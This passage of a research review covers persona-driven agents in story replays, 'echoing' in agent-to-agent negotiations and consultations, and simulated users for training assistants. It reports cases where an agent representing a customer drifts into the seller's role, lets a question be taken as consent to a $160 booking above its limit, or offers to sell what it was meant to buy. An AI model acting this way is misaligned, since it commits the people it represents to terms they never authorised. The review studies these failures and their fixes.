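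If Sela confronts Yola, her persona may be the reason, or the model might have done the same with any character in that situation. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues went back to the moment of the decision, replaced the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and had the same model choose again. They kept Sela's name, location, factual memories and the story so far. At some points, the model investigated or confronted someone directly when it had the persona, but waited or approached cautiously without it.

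The researchers describe each choice as the product of two factors:

$$P_M(a \mid c, h) = \frac{q_c(a, h) \times w_M(a, h)}{\sum_b q_c(b, h) \times w_M(b, h)}$$

The left side is the probability that model $M$ chooses action $a$, given the persona $c$ and the story so far $h$. The factor $q_c$ is how strongly the persona calls for the action, and $w_M$ is how readily the model produces it regardless of the persona. Dividing by the sum over every possible action $b$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for Sela with invented weights.

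| | Wait | Ask Yola for help | Confront Yola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona's weight | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Model's weight | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Probability | 26% | 52% | 22% |

The persona makes a confrontation more likely and the model makes waiting more likely, so Sela will most likely ask for help. An action with a model weight of zero would never happen, however high its persona weight. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to interpret their results but do not estimate the two factors. Removing the persona shows roughly what the model's factor does alone.

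They recorded the strength of each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold (wait or keep things as they are), press (pursue a goal by ordinary means), oppose, and cross a line (use force, threats, theft or deception). A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the persona and the situation without seeing the action, then named the step the persona called for, plus a neighbouring step if the persona clearly supported it.

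Adherence is the share of decisions in which the character's action falls within this range. Efficacy is the share in which the action falls within the range and differs from the step the model chose without the persona. Suppose Sela's persona calls for opposing Yola, and she does. If the model would have waited without the persona, the decision counts towards both measures. If it would have opposed Yola anyway, the decision counts only towards adherence.

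### How the replays differed from the authors' versions

The judge scored each replay and its canon at five checkpoints on four seven-point scales: mood, plot intensity, progress towards settling the central conflict, and warmth between the characters. On average, every model's replays scored below the canons on all four, and 23 of the 24 differences were statistically significant. Progress differed most, with the canons gaining 3.05 points between the first checkpoint and the last and the replays gaining less than one.

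Only seven replays ended with a goal achieved. Another 13 reached some other resolution, such as a failed goal, 118 stalled, and 102 ran out of rounds or time while the story was still moving. In one original script, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin. In the replays with all six models, she has neither accepted nor refused it by the end.

Zhang and colleagues contrast the seven successes with the 39 canons that resolve their central conflict, but these are different measures. The gap is still very large on the progress scale alone, where 39 of the 40 canons scored 6 or 7 at the end, compared with 44 of the 240 replays (18%).

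Their description of the replays as flatter and cooler also needs qualification. The replays fell short of the originals in mood and warmth mainly for the Chinese scripts, whose authors had written bright, affectionate endings. At the last checkpoint, the replays of those scripts were more eventful than the originals by 0.4 to 2.4 points, presumably because the authors had wound the plot down by then. The replays of the English stories were less eventful than the originals by 0.8 to 2.1 points.

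### What the personas changed

The models kept to their personas during the replays, whereas agents sometimes drift from their roles in conversation. At five points in each replay, the researchers interviewed the characters about their knowledge, relationships and traits, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions couldn't affect the story. The six models' average scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100 and did not typically decline over time.

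These scores come partly from the story, since GPT-5.5's characters averaged 79 even without personas. Depending on the model, 17% to 34% of characters failed a stricter test of whether the persona stayed present. The main analysis excludes these characters and covers 2,824 of the 3,846 decisions the judge labelled.

In those decisions, adherence was 80% to 86%, but efficacy was only 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 16% to 18% for the other models. The model's default action already suited the persona in about three-quarters of decisions, so a character could be faithful without the persona changing the decision. Three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels gave slightly higher adherence than the judge's (73% compared with 69%) and lower efficacy (18% compared with 25%). The sample was chosen to include many disagreements, so these figures differ from the main ones.

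Efficacy probably understates the persona's influence. The model wrote the story so far with the persona in place, so Sela's earlier boldness can carry over into a choice made without the persona. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, the true share of choices that the persona changed lies between efficacy and adherence, or between 17% and 86% for GPT-5.5.

A more direct test ran all 40 stories on GPT-5.5 with no personas from the start. These replays left the central conflict even less settled, and none ended with a goal achieved. The personas therefore moved the stories towards a resolution, though rarely far enough to reach one.

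Characters sometimes described themselves accurately but did not act accordingly. Lady Isolde Varne, from another English story, puts her supremacy above any moral restraint. Played by Claude Sonnet 5, she affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for her traits. But when a decision called for force under her persona, she chose a more cautious course, as the model did without the persona. Across characters, trait scores correlated only weakly with efficacy (−0.22 to 0.09).

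The next table compares the characters' actions with what their personas called for, across all six models. The last column shows what remains after the previous two columns.

| Persona calls for | Share of decisions (%) | Action matches (%) | Action is weaker (%) | Action is stronger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5 | 67 | 0 | 33 |
| Hold | 6.8 | 69 | 3 | 28 |
| Press | 52.9 | 86 | 3 | 11 |
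| Oppose | 18.3 | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| Cross a line | 17.5 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. The choices made without personas support this conclusion, since they were weaker than the persona called for in about one decision in six and stronger in one in ten. With personas, however, the characters' actions were stronger than called for about 10% of the time and weaker about 7% of the time, weighted by the share of decisions.

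The limits of the scale also affect the pattern, because no action can be weaker than yielding or stronger than crossing a line. The characters were therefore not timid in general, but they did hold back in a fifth of the decisions that called for crossing a line, and a plot may depend on a single theft, threat or lie.

### Consistent characters in a stalled story

A persona usually leaves a character several reasonable choices, and the author picks the one that the plot needs. Suppose the ending depends on six decisions, and a model playing the character has a 70% chance of making the author's choice each time. It would make all six of the author's choices in $0.7^6 \approx 12\%$ of replays, although the character might be consistent with its persona in the other 88% too.

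Characters with conflicting goals can also block one another by staying in character. In GPT-5.5's replay of Isolde's story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job at her manor and want to collect their pay and leave. Isolde orders her servant to put them in separate rooms. Caspar refuses to leave Nell, in line with his persona. Without the persona, the model had him move towards his room while looking for exits.

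The persona made Caspar bolder, but the situation hardly changed. At the end of the round, he and Nell were still indoors, unpaid and under watch. An author could break the deadlock by having the servant disobey or a stranger knock at the door, but no agent in ANIMASK had that job.

### Other explanations for the stalled plots

Research on writing without role-play supports the idea that a model's default way of writing limits its characters. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue human stories. Human writers tend to stay on a topic for a while and then shift abruptly. The model's rhythm of topic shifts was 8% more even than theirs before any training as an assistant and 22% more even afterwards. Conflict and surprise also became rarer with that training.

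In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues had leading models play 800 fictional characters. Average scores for staying in character fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and selfish ones, so models begin to struggle well before a character is outright evil. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) reports that the later stages of training widen this gap substantially.

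But the design of ANIMASK may have contributed to the stalled plots. Every character's prompt put fidelity above drama and described caution, hesitation and waiting as acceptable. The same worldkeeper also decided the consequences in every replay. Either could have moved six different models in the same direction.

The canon is also only one possible continuation, and another human writer might have left Sela's town without water too. The study has no second human version of any story, so some of the distance from the canon may come from having a different writer, whether human or model.

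The most important limitation for the question of authorial intent is that the characters never learned the author's plan, so the replays can't show whether a model would follow a plan it knew. According to *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), when models write whole short stories, their characters are more likely than human-written ones to reach a definite conclusion. The endings may even be too tidy. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured narrative tension by how hard a story's ending is to predict, and top models' stories had less tension than any other collection tested.

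The open endings in ANIMASK are therefore probably due largely to the lack of a director. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in interactive fiction, where each turn sounds good but the story never progresses. Its system includes an agent that checks whether the plot has advanced and forces a resolution once a stretch of the story reaches fourteen exchanges.

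### Counting the points that an author requires

An author may be happy with many different continuations, so distance from the canon is a crude measure of intent. Clerc, Sallak and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative*, propose a more direct one. The author marks certain situations as "islands" that the story has to pass through. If there are $m$ islands and a story $\pi$ passes through $m'(\pi)$ of them, its score is

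$$\text{IslandsRate}(\pi) = \frac{m'(\pi)}{m}$$

Their example is a version of Little Red Riding Hood in which the player is the hunter and the story is complete when the grandmother has the cake. The author marks one island, which requires the wolf to have swallowed the girl or her grandmother and the hunter to kill it with the victim still inside. A hunter who shoots the wolf before it swallows either of them may still complete the story, but misses the island. The measure can therefore be used to distinguish a story that is only finished from one that follows the author's intended course.

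A story could also pass through every island but depart far from the author's idea between them. Clerc and colleagues therefore add a score that compares the story with the full set of plans the author would accept, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (a perfect match). They don't specify how to calculate this score, and they tested only the island count.

In that test, GPT-5 mini played the hunter 100 times with each of several managers, programs that decide what happens after each action. A manager that allowed the player to invent actions averaged an island score of 0.42. One that allowed only scripted actions averaged 0.61, but it accepted 11% of the player's proposals, compared with 49% for the first manager.

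Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, tested a manager that gives each character its own persona and goals, but no information about the author's plan, and lets it act independently. This manager scored 0.04 for author intent, while two managers without such characters scored 0.47 and 0.44. This version of the score combines an island score, for reaching the story points the author required, with the share of events that the author scripted. Any event that a character invents therefore lowers it, even one that fits the story well. But if the score is a plain average of its two parts, the island score was at most 0.08, so the characters also missed nearly all the required points.

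### Testing a system that knows the plan

A fair test would change only who knows the plan. Sela's author might require that she talk to Yola, that Yola learn who is going thirsty, and that water reach the poor districts. The same model would play the same personas in three conditions: with no plan, with a plan that only a director can read, and with one that the characters can read too. Researchers would count how many of the required points each version reached and also measure adherence.

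If the characters reached more plot points and stayed just as faithful to their personas, the missing plan was probably the main problem. If they reached more only by acting against their personas, the author's plot and characters would be in conflict, and the author would have to change one of them. If they still reached few, the model's default behavior would become a more likely explanation.

The island count requires an explicit record of the story world, such as who is where and who has water. A story told only in prose has no such record, so researchers would have to reconstruct one or build a system that maintains it. *EvoSpark* (He, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with suitable settings for the comparison. Its director agent can enforce a detailed tree of events, guide the characters to a few key points or leave the plot entirely to them.

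Results for single narrators suggest that models can depart from a planned story even when they have been given the plot. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, gave six models the planned plots of 100 films and had them narrate for a simulated player who tried to skip or overturn parts of the story. Each run stopped at the first confirmed contradiction. DeepSeek-V3.2 got furthest, covering 15.4% of the plot steps on average. GPT-5.2 lasted about twice as many turns but covered only 9.9%. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini covered 21.5%, compared with 16.6% with the difficult one.

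The most common failure was contradicting an established fact, which is a problem of keeping track of the story rather than of cautious characters. A human narrator completed all 13 steps of *Iron Man* in 19 turns, so the task is possible, though this result comes from one person and one film. No model completed more than two of the steps, and GPT-5.2 completed one step over 73 turns.

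## Agents that speak for the user and take on the other side's role

Developers build agents that speak for users because guiding a model step by step takes time, and sometimes expertise that the user lacks. But while contradicting the plot when narrating a film harms the story, an agent that misrepresents a user's intent can commit them to something they didn't want.

### CAMEL: one agent plays the user

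An early system, *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), replaced the user with a second agent. A person supplied only an idea and two roles. In the main example, the idea was a stock-trading bot. A Stock Trader agent acted as the user and a Python Programmer agent as the assistant, both running on GPT-3.5.

Another agent, the task specifier, first made the idea more detailed, following instructions to be "creative and imaginative". It specified that the bot should monitor social media for comments about a stock and trade on their mood, which the person hadn't asked for. The Trader then gave one instruction at a time, such as installing certain software libraries. The Programmer answered each with a solution and the words "Next request", until the Trader sent a code word meaning the task was done.

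The two nearly symmetrical prompts each stated the agent's own role and its partner's, followed by "Never flip roles!" The Programmer's prompt also included "Never instruct me!", and the Trader's required the agent to give instructions rather than ask questions.

These lines were a response to failures in earlier conversations. In role flipping, the assistant started giving instructions and the user agent followed them. Some assistants only repeated the instruction, or promised to act and then didn't. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye indefinitely. A program therefore ended the conversation if the assistant gave an instruction, if the user agent gave none for three rounds, or after 40 messages.

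People preferred CAMEL's solution to a single GPT-3.5 answer in 76.3% of 453 votes, and the single answer in 10.4%. However, GPT-4 condensed each CAMEL conversation into the solution people saw, so some of the preference may be for a stronger model's writing. A model also invented the tasks, so the user agent wasn't representing a real person's wishes.

### A hotel booking with an agent on each side

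CAMEL's two agents shared a goal, but a buyer and a seller want different things. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) studied what happens when each side has its own agent. They use "echoing" to describe a failure in which an agent drops its assigned role and speaks or acts like its conversation partner.

In the sample prompt for their hotel test, the customer's agent has to book one night with a king bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150. It gains a point for every dollar below the limit, loses a point for every dollar above it, and gains three points each for breakfast and late checkout. The hotel's agent earns points for profit, completing a booking and selling extras. Neither agent can see the other's instructions, tools or score.

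In one conversation, the customer's agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the hotel's on GPT-4o. The hotel's agent said that late checkout would add $20 to the price of Room 103, for a total of $160, and asked whether to proceed. The customer's agent replied, "I've saved that offer for you", and told the hotel's agent that it would be getting Room 103, without accepting, refusing or bargaining. It asked whether it could assist with anything else or whether the hotel's agent would like to finalize the booking. The hotel's agent confirmed the room at $160.

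The customer's agent never clearly accepted the price, and the hotel's agent treated a question as consent. If the limit was $150, as in the sample prompt, late checkout was also a bad purchase, since it subtracted 20 points and added three. But the customer's agent had apparently asked about late checkout before it began echoing the hotel's agent, so echoing may not explain that choice.

In a supply-chain test, a buyer's agent running on o3 took on the supplier's role. When the supplier's agent said that it had no details on a certain type of battery cell, the buyer's agent responded with a formal proposal to sell 100,000 of the cells at $3.20 each.

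### Which agents echo, and when

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 22 customer configurations (models at different reasoning settings) against three sellers, for 66 pairings and more than 2,500 conversations. The agents negotiated hotel bookings, car sales and supply-chain purchases. Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the type of deal.

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
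|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supply chains |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

GPT-4o judged whether each conversation contained echoing. It agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations, though it flagged slightly too many. In another sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations and three other model judges flagged between 38% and 46%, so the exact rates depend on the judge.

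Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that averaged 9.6 turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the model pays less attention to its instructions as the conversation grows. The timing also fits a simpler explanation. By the seventh or eighth turn the agents are often confirming a deal, and models have probably seen many confirmations written by hotels and few by guests.

The researchers also ran consultations between a doctor and a patient, where most models echoed less often, with GPT-5 doing so in 2% of conversations and the Gemini models in 15% to 18%. In one case the patient's agent interpreted its own blood-sugar readings and told the doctor that "your diabetes" might be poorly controlled. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps the agents stay in their roles. Llama-3.1-8B, however, echoed in 30% of consultations, far more than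 in its negotiations.

### How a completed deal can hide a loss

A conversation counted as successful if it ended in a transaction, and 93.2% of all runs did. The researchers looked for echoing only in those runs, so every case they found was also a success by the usual measure. A company that tracked only completed bookings would not detect the echoing.

Echoing doesn't always harm the user. In one car sale, the dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a Toyota and $500 more for a backup camera. The buyer's agent, talking like a dealer, said it could "include" the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent agreed, which saved the buyer $1,000. In another hotel booking, the customer's agent got a room with breakfast and late checkout for $140 before it started welcoming the guest to the hotel.

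Staying in role doesn't guarantee a good deal either. Shekkizhar and colleagues present a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4 as a success because the customer's agent sounded like a customer throughout. It objected that $170 was stretching its budget, then accepted $175 with breakfast included. The researchers report that the value of deals varied widely within a single set-up, but they don't compare deals with and without echoing, so the average cost of echoing to users is unknown.

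Measuring that harm requires a record of what the user authorized. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) bases its standard on the law governing agents who act for others. The agent must not accept terms worse than the person's limit, exceed its authority or reveal confidential facts. It succeeds by reaching an agreement within those bounds when one exists and by walking away when none does. The benchmark separately tracks whether the agent misreports an offer and whether it persists when the other side stonewalls. By this standard, the $160 booking would be a failure if the customer's limit was $150, regardless of the voice the agent used.

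An agent can also pass a narrow test and still fail the user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that an agent may keep every secret yet give in on price under pressure. The benchmark includes ordinary requests that the agent should carry out, because an agent that refuses every request leaks nothing but is useless.

Users may not notice a poor result. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings and closed 186 deals. According to Shopifreaks' report on the project (2026), people whose agents ran on weaker models got objectively worse outcomes but didn't appear to notice. The difference came from the models' ability, and neither account mentions echoing.

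### Prompts, reasoning and a required role field

Shekkizhar and colleagues first tried stronger wording. In the minimal prompt, they told the model only that it was a customer agent. In the strongest, they added that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. This helped some models a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with every prompt.

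Reasoning before replying reduced echoing only slightly. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and the rates were almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In the published reasoning, agents seldom check whose side they are on. For example, one agent acting for a customer planned a polite sign-off to "the user", by which it meant the hotel.

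The most effective change required the agent to fill in two fields in each reply, first a short description of its role and then its message. The program passed only the message to the other side. Because the role description came immediately before the message, it could influence the message's wording. With this format, echoing fell to 9%.

The 9% figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Shekkizhar and colleagues left out Gemini 2.5, which had some of the highest rates, because of technical problems with structured output. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the averages of 32.8% and 37.7%, which include Gemini.

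Reminders in the wrong place made the problem worse. In another test, the program periodically added a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of the agent's last message in the conversation history, and agents began copying the reminder into the messages they sent. One customer's agent told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, offered further help, and then added a line saying it was a customer agent.

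A different form of reminder can work. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions in which models gradually lost the manner of a helpful assistant. Inserting a single exchange restored it, but condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably restore it. The inserted exchange seems to make a model more compliant in general, so it may not be correcting the drift itself.

### SPASM: the transcript from each agent's side

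In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) generated artificial dialogues between a Client with a persona, such as someone worried about money, and a Responder who listens or advises. They changed how the program presents the conversation to each agent.

Chat models normally receive a conversation as a series of messages labelled "user" or "assistant", and they are trained to continue as the assistant. If two agents share one labelled transcript, the labels can be right for only one of them. The Client may then receive the Responder's advice labelled "assistant", as though the Client had written it.

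SPASM stores each message with its speaker's name and relabels the whole history before an agent replies. For agent $i$, the label of a message by speaker $s$ is

$$\phi_i(s) = \begin{cases} \text{SELF} & \text{if } s = i \\ \text{PARTNER} & \text{if } s \neq i \end{cases}$$

The words and their order stay the same. Luo and Laban compared this method with an ordinary shared transcript in all nine pairings of three models. The table shows how often human annotators found echoing when the agents used the shared transcript.

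| Client's model | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With relabelling, the annotators found no echoing in any pairing, but a model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of those conversations. These may be false alarms, although when the judge flagged shared-transcript conversations, the annotators almost always agreed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether annotators read every relabelled conversation or only the flagged ones. Relabelling clearly reduced echoing by a large amount, but "eliminated" may be too strong.

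Relabelling had a smaller effect on persona drift, the gradual loss of an assigned persona, which can evidently happen even when an agent stays on its own side of the conversation. Luo and Laban asked the Client about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation before the conversation and at intervals during it, then measured the embedding distance (one minus the cosine) between the first answers and the later ones. Relabelling reduced drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question, though the reduction was not significant for DeepSeek's answers about motivation.

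### Three explanations for the slips

Luo and Laban offer three hypotheses, which they did not test separately. One is that confusing labels lead an agent to continue in its partner's voice. Another is that models trained as assistants tend to revert to that role. The third is a feedback loop, in which one agent's slip enters the transcript and makes further slips by both agents more likely.

The effect of relabelling is the best evidence for the labelling hypothesis. In a published example, the Client says it feels overwhelmed by financial planning, then in its next message asks the Responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" This switch in roles happens so early that the length of the conversation is unlikely to be the cause.

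Experiments on models' internal activity also show that labels can determine the role a model takes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in messages with different labels. In 13 of 25 open models, internal activity distinguished text labelled as the model's own, and seven of those models could also identify it as their own. In a guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number. When the researchers edited the internal marker of ownership, models became more or less likely to act as the player who had chosen the number, as predicted.

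Labels can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Salesforce experiments, each agent kept its own version of the history, and the code for the failed reminders labels an agent's own messages as the assistant's. If the main tests used the same format, the labels were already correct from each agent's side, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two-thirds of conversations. SPASM's method would probably have changed little in those tests.

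Assistant training could explain why customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents, since a seller's job resembles an assistant's. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that better assistants were worse at playing users. But GPT-5's low echoing rates show that a capable assistant can stay in a customer's role.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the conflict inside a model, mainly Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on the same conversations as the user and as the assistant, then took the difference between its average internal activity in the two roles. The resulting "user" direction pointed modestly away from most assistant traits, such as being cooperative and accommodating. When the model played a user, its activity along this direction weakened over successive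 turns.

The assistant's messages in that last test came from recorded conversations, so the simulated user's slips could not affect them. The simulated user still drifted from its role, which suggests that drift doesn't need a feedback loop, although a loop could speed it up.

The direct evidence for a loop is mostly anecdotal. Sellers' agents often went along with a reversed role, and in the budgeting example the Responder thanked the Client for its support. A better test would be to take conversations just after a first slip, correct that message in half of them, and count the later slips in both groups.

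### From bargaining to creative work

Role slips also occur outside bargaining, between agents that share a goal, as in CAMEL. *What are you talking about*, a blog post by researchers who paired Designer and Programmer agents on a small mathematical game, describes the agents forming echo chambers instead of collaborating. It warns that very similar messages between agents can be mistaken for success.

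The echoing rates themselves probably don't apply to other settings. They varied widely even among three kinds of sale, and most models had lower rates in medical consultations. Agents may keep fictional roles even more reliably, since the characters in ANIMASK mostly kept their personas while their plots stalled.

Creative work also makes echoing harder to define. A hotel guest has no reason to talk like a receptionist, but members of a brainstorming group are supposed to take up one another's ideas. The Environmentalist in the umbrella discussion was collaborating when it built on a teammate's idea, but its persona contributed nothing once it submitted a teammate's whole list as its own. Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with doctors and patients, who legitimately share knowledge.

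The risk is clearest when an agent represents someone in the group. Suppose one agent speaks for the volunteer with the broken umbrellas, who has ruled out drills, and a designer agent proposes a pavilion that needs one. If the volunteer's agent started describing how "we" could set up a drilling station, it would have switched to the designer's side, even if the discussion stayed friendly and produced a finished plan. Using the designer's vocabulary would be harmless as long as the agent still rejected the drill.

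Relabelling and a required role field could both help such an agent, but no published study has tested either in a creative group. SPASM handles two agents with fixed roles. Luo and Laban describe how to extend the labels to several partners. But a brainstorming agent may also change roles on purpose, for example from proposing ideas to judging them, and it can't work out its current role from a label that only identifies who wrote a message.

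## Simulated users as a way to learn and test what a user wants

CAMEL's user agent and the echoing hotel customers acted in place of a person, but a model can also play the user so that an assistant can practice. Developers prompt or train a model to play the person the assistant serves, let the assistant talk to this simulated user, and score how well the assistant finds out what the user wants. This is cheap, and no real customer suffers from a bad answer. But the assistant learns to satisfy the simulated user, and real people may want something different.

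### How CollabLLM rewards a question

Developers usually reward a model for each reply by itself, so an answer that looks finished tends to score better than a question, even when the request is vague. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each reply based on how well the conversation went afterwards. Their assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o-mini played the user.

In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is complete code that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. Reply B asks which splitting method to use and how to handle errors. The reward for each reply comes from these steps:

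1. The simulated user receives a goal that the assistant can't see, in this case the full programming problem.
2. The simulated user responds to the reply, the assistant answers, and they continue for a set number of turns.
3. A program scores the whole conversation, including the simulated part.
4. The average score over the sampled continuations becomes the reward for the present reply.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

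In symbols, the reward for reply $m_j$ is

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\bigl[R(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\bigr]$$

where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the hidden goal. The score $R$ adds the quality of the final solution to a model judge's rating of the interaction, then subtracts a penalty for length.

A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred reply A. Both replies scored zero when the solution was tested, because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. With two or three simulated turns, B scored much higher because the simulated user's answers led to code that passed every test.

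Because the hidden goal stays fixed, the method rewards an assistant for uncovering an intent the user already has. The writers who used Constella, however, were still working out what they wanted.

### Documents written with simulated and real users

For document writing, Wu and colleagues used 100 articles from the website Medium as goals. The simulated user worked from a summary of the article, and the researchers compared the final document with the original using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share.

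| Assistant | BLEU | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity (model judge, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 |
| Llama with a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 |

Interactivity rose far more than BLEU, which measures the match with the article and improved by only 1.8 points over the prompted model. The larger gain in interactivity is unsurprising, since the training reward included a model judge's rating of much the same quality. A version trained with another algorithm reached 38.5 for BLEU and 78 for interactivity. BLEU is a narrow measure of intent, because a user might be happy with a document that shares few phrases with the article.

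CollabLLM's tendency to ask clarifying questions carried over to a question-answering test it had not been trained on. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, up from 10%.

In the study with people, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each had at least eight turns with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and writing took 10.4% less time than with the original model. About 57% of the people who used CollabLLM scored their document 9 or 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. One person said that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had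 already given.

### Changing only the simulated user

CollabLLM's gains could come from the reward, the simulated user or both. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated user. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same judges and algorithm. One copy practised with a larger Qwen model instructed to play a user. Another practised with a version of that larger model trained on WildChat, a collection of messages people sent to ChatGPT.

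The researchers then had 283 people do writing tasks modelled on those in the CollabLLM study. At each turn, people chose between replies from two assistants. The assistant trained with the role-played user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat-trained user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-played user.

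In simulation, the role-play method raised its assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the simulated user from its training, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with the WildChat-trained one. People didn't notice the improvement, so testing only with the simulated user from training would have misled a developer.

This shows that role-play with an ordinary chat model isn't enough by itself. It doesn't refute the CollabLLM result, because Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, a different simulated user and a different reward.

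Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-played user more realistic, first with real opening messages and then with personas such as an impatient user. On WildBench, where model judges score responses to real requests, the assistant's win rate over its untrained version was 55% with plain role-play, 61% with the personas and 68% with the WildChat-trained user. The WildChat-trained user has some advantage on WildBench, whose requests also come from WildChat users, but it also did better in the study with people.

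Using a bigger model as the simulated user brought no significant gain unless that model had been trained on human messages. The choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing and had no significant effect on maths or coding, where the answer depends less on the user's taste.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both groups brought the same 165 problems to an airline or shop assistant running on GPT-5.2. The problems came from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

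The researchers combined six scores, each out of 100, into an index of likeness. Four cover communication style, the sharing of information, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth measures whether the assistant succeeds about as often as it does with people, and the sixth whether the simulated user rates it as people do. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the most lifelike simulator, the index was

$$\frac{45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3}{6} \approx 76.0$$

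When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another, the index was 92.7. Simulated users differed from people most in communication style, by a wide margin. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote a short message in 1% of turns, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to change approach politely when people would have complained.

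These habits made the assistant's job easier. It solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. GPT-5.1 also rated the assistant much more humanlike than people did. In a small test, telling GPT-5-mini about the differences and asking it to behave accordingly brought some of its habits closer to people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The people in the comparison were also partly role-playing, since they acted out written descriptions of customers. Someone who had lost a real refund might be even less patient than they were.

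τ-bench's own measure of success adds another difficulty, because it checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends in an expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. A more realistic user therefore wouldn't be enough to show whether the assistant had met the person's intent.

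*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users can either underestimate or overestimate how well an assistant does with real people. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria brought 18 τ-bench shopping tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The tasks ranged from ones the assistant had always failed with simulated users to ones it had always completed. With Americans, it completed 31% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39% of those it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Chance may explain some of this, because the difficulty ratings were based on only five simulated attempts per task.

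The fit also varied between groups of people. The average error in predicted success was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who also completed fewer tasks. In a separate test on all 115 shopping tasks, changing the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the same assistant's success rate from 67% to 76%.

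### Why a model trained to assist plays an easy customer

Developers train assistants to write complete, clear and well-organized text, and to go along with the other party. But people asking for help often leave things out because typing takes effort, reveal what they want in stages, and stop when they have had enough.

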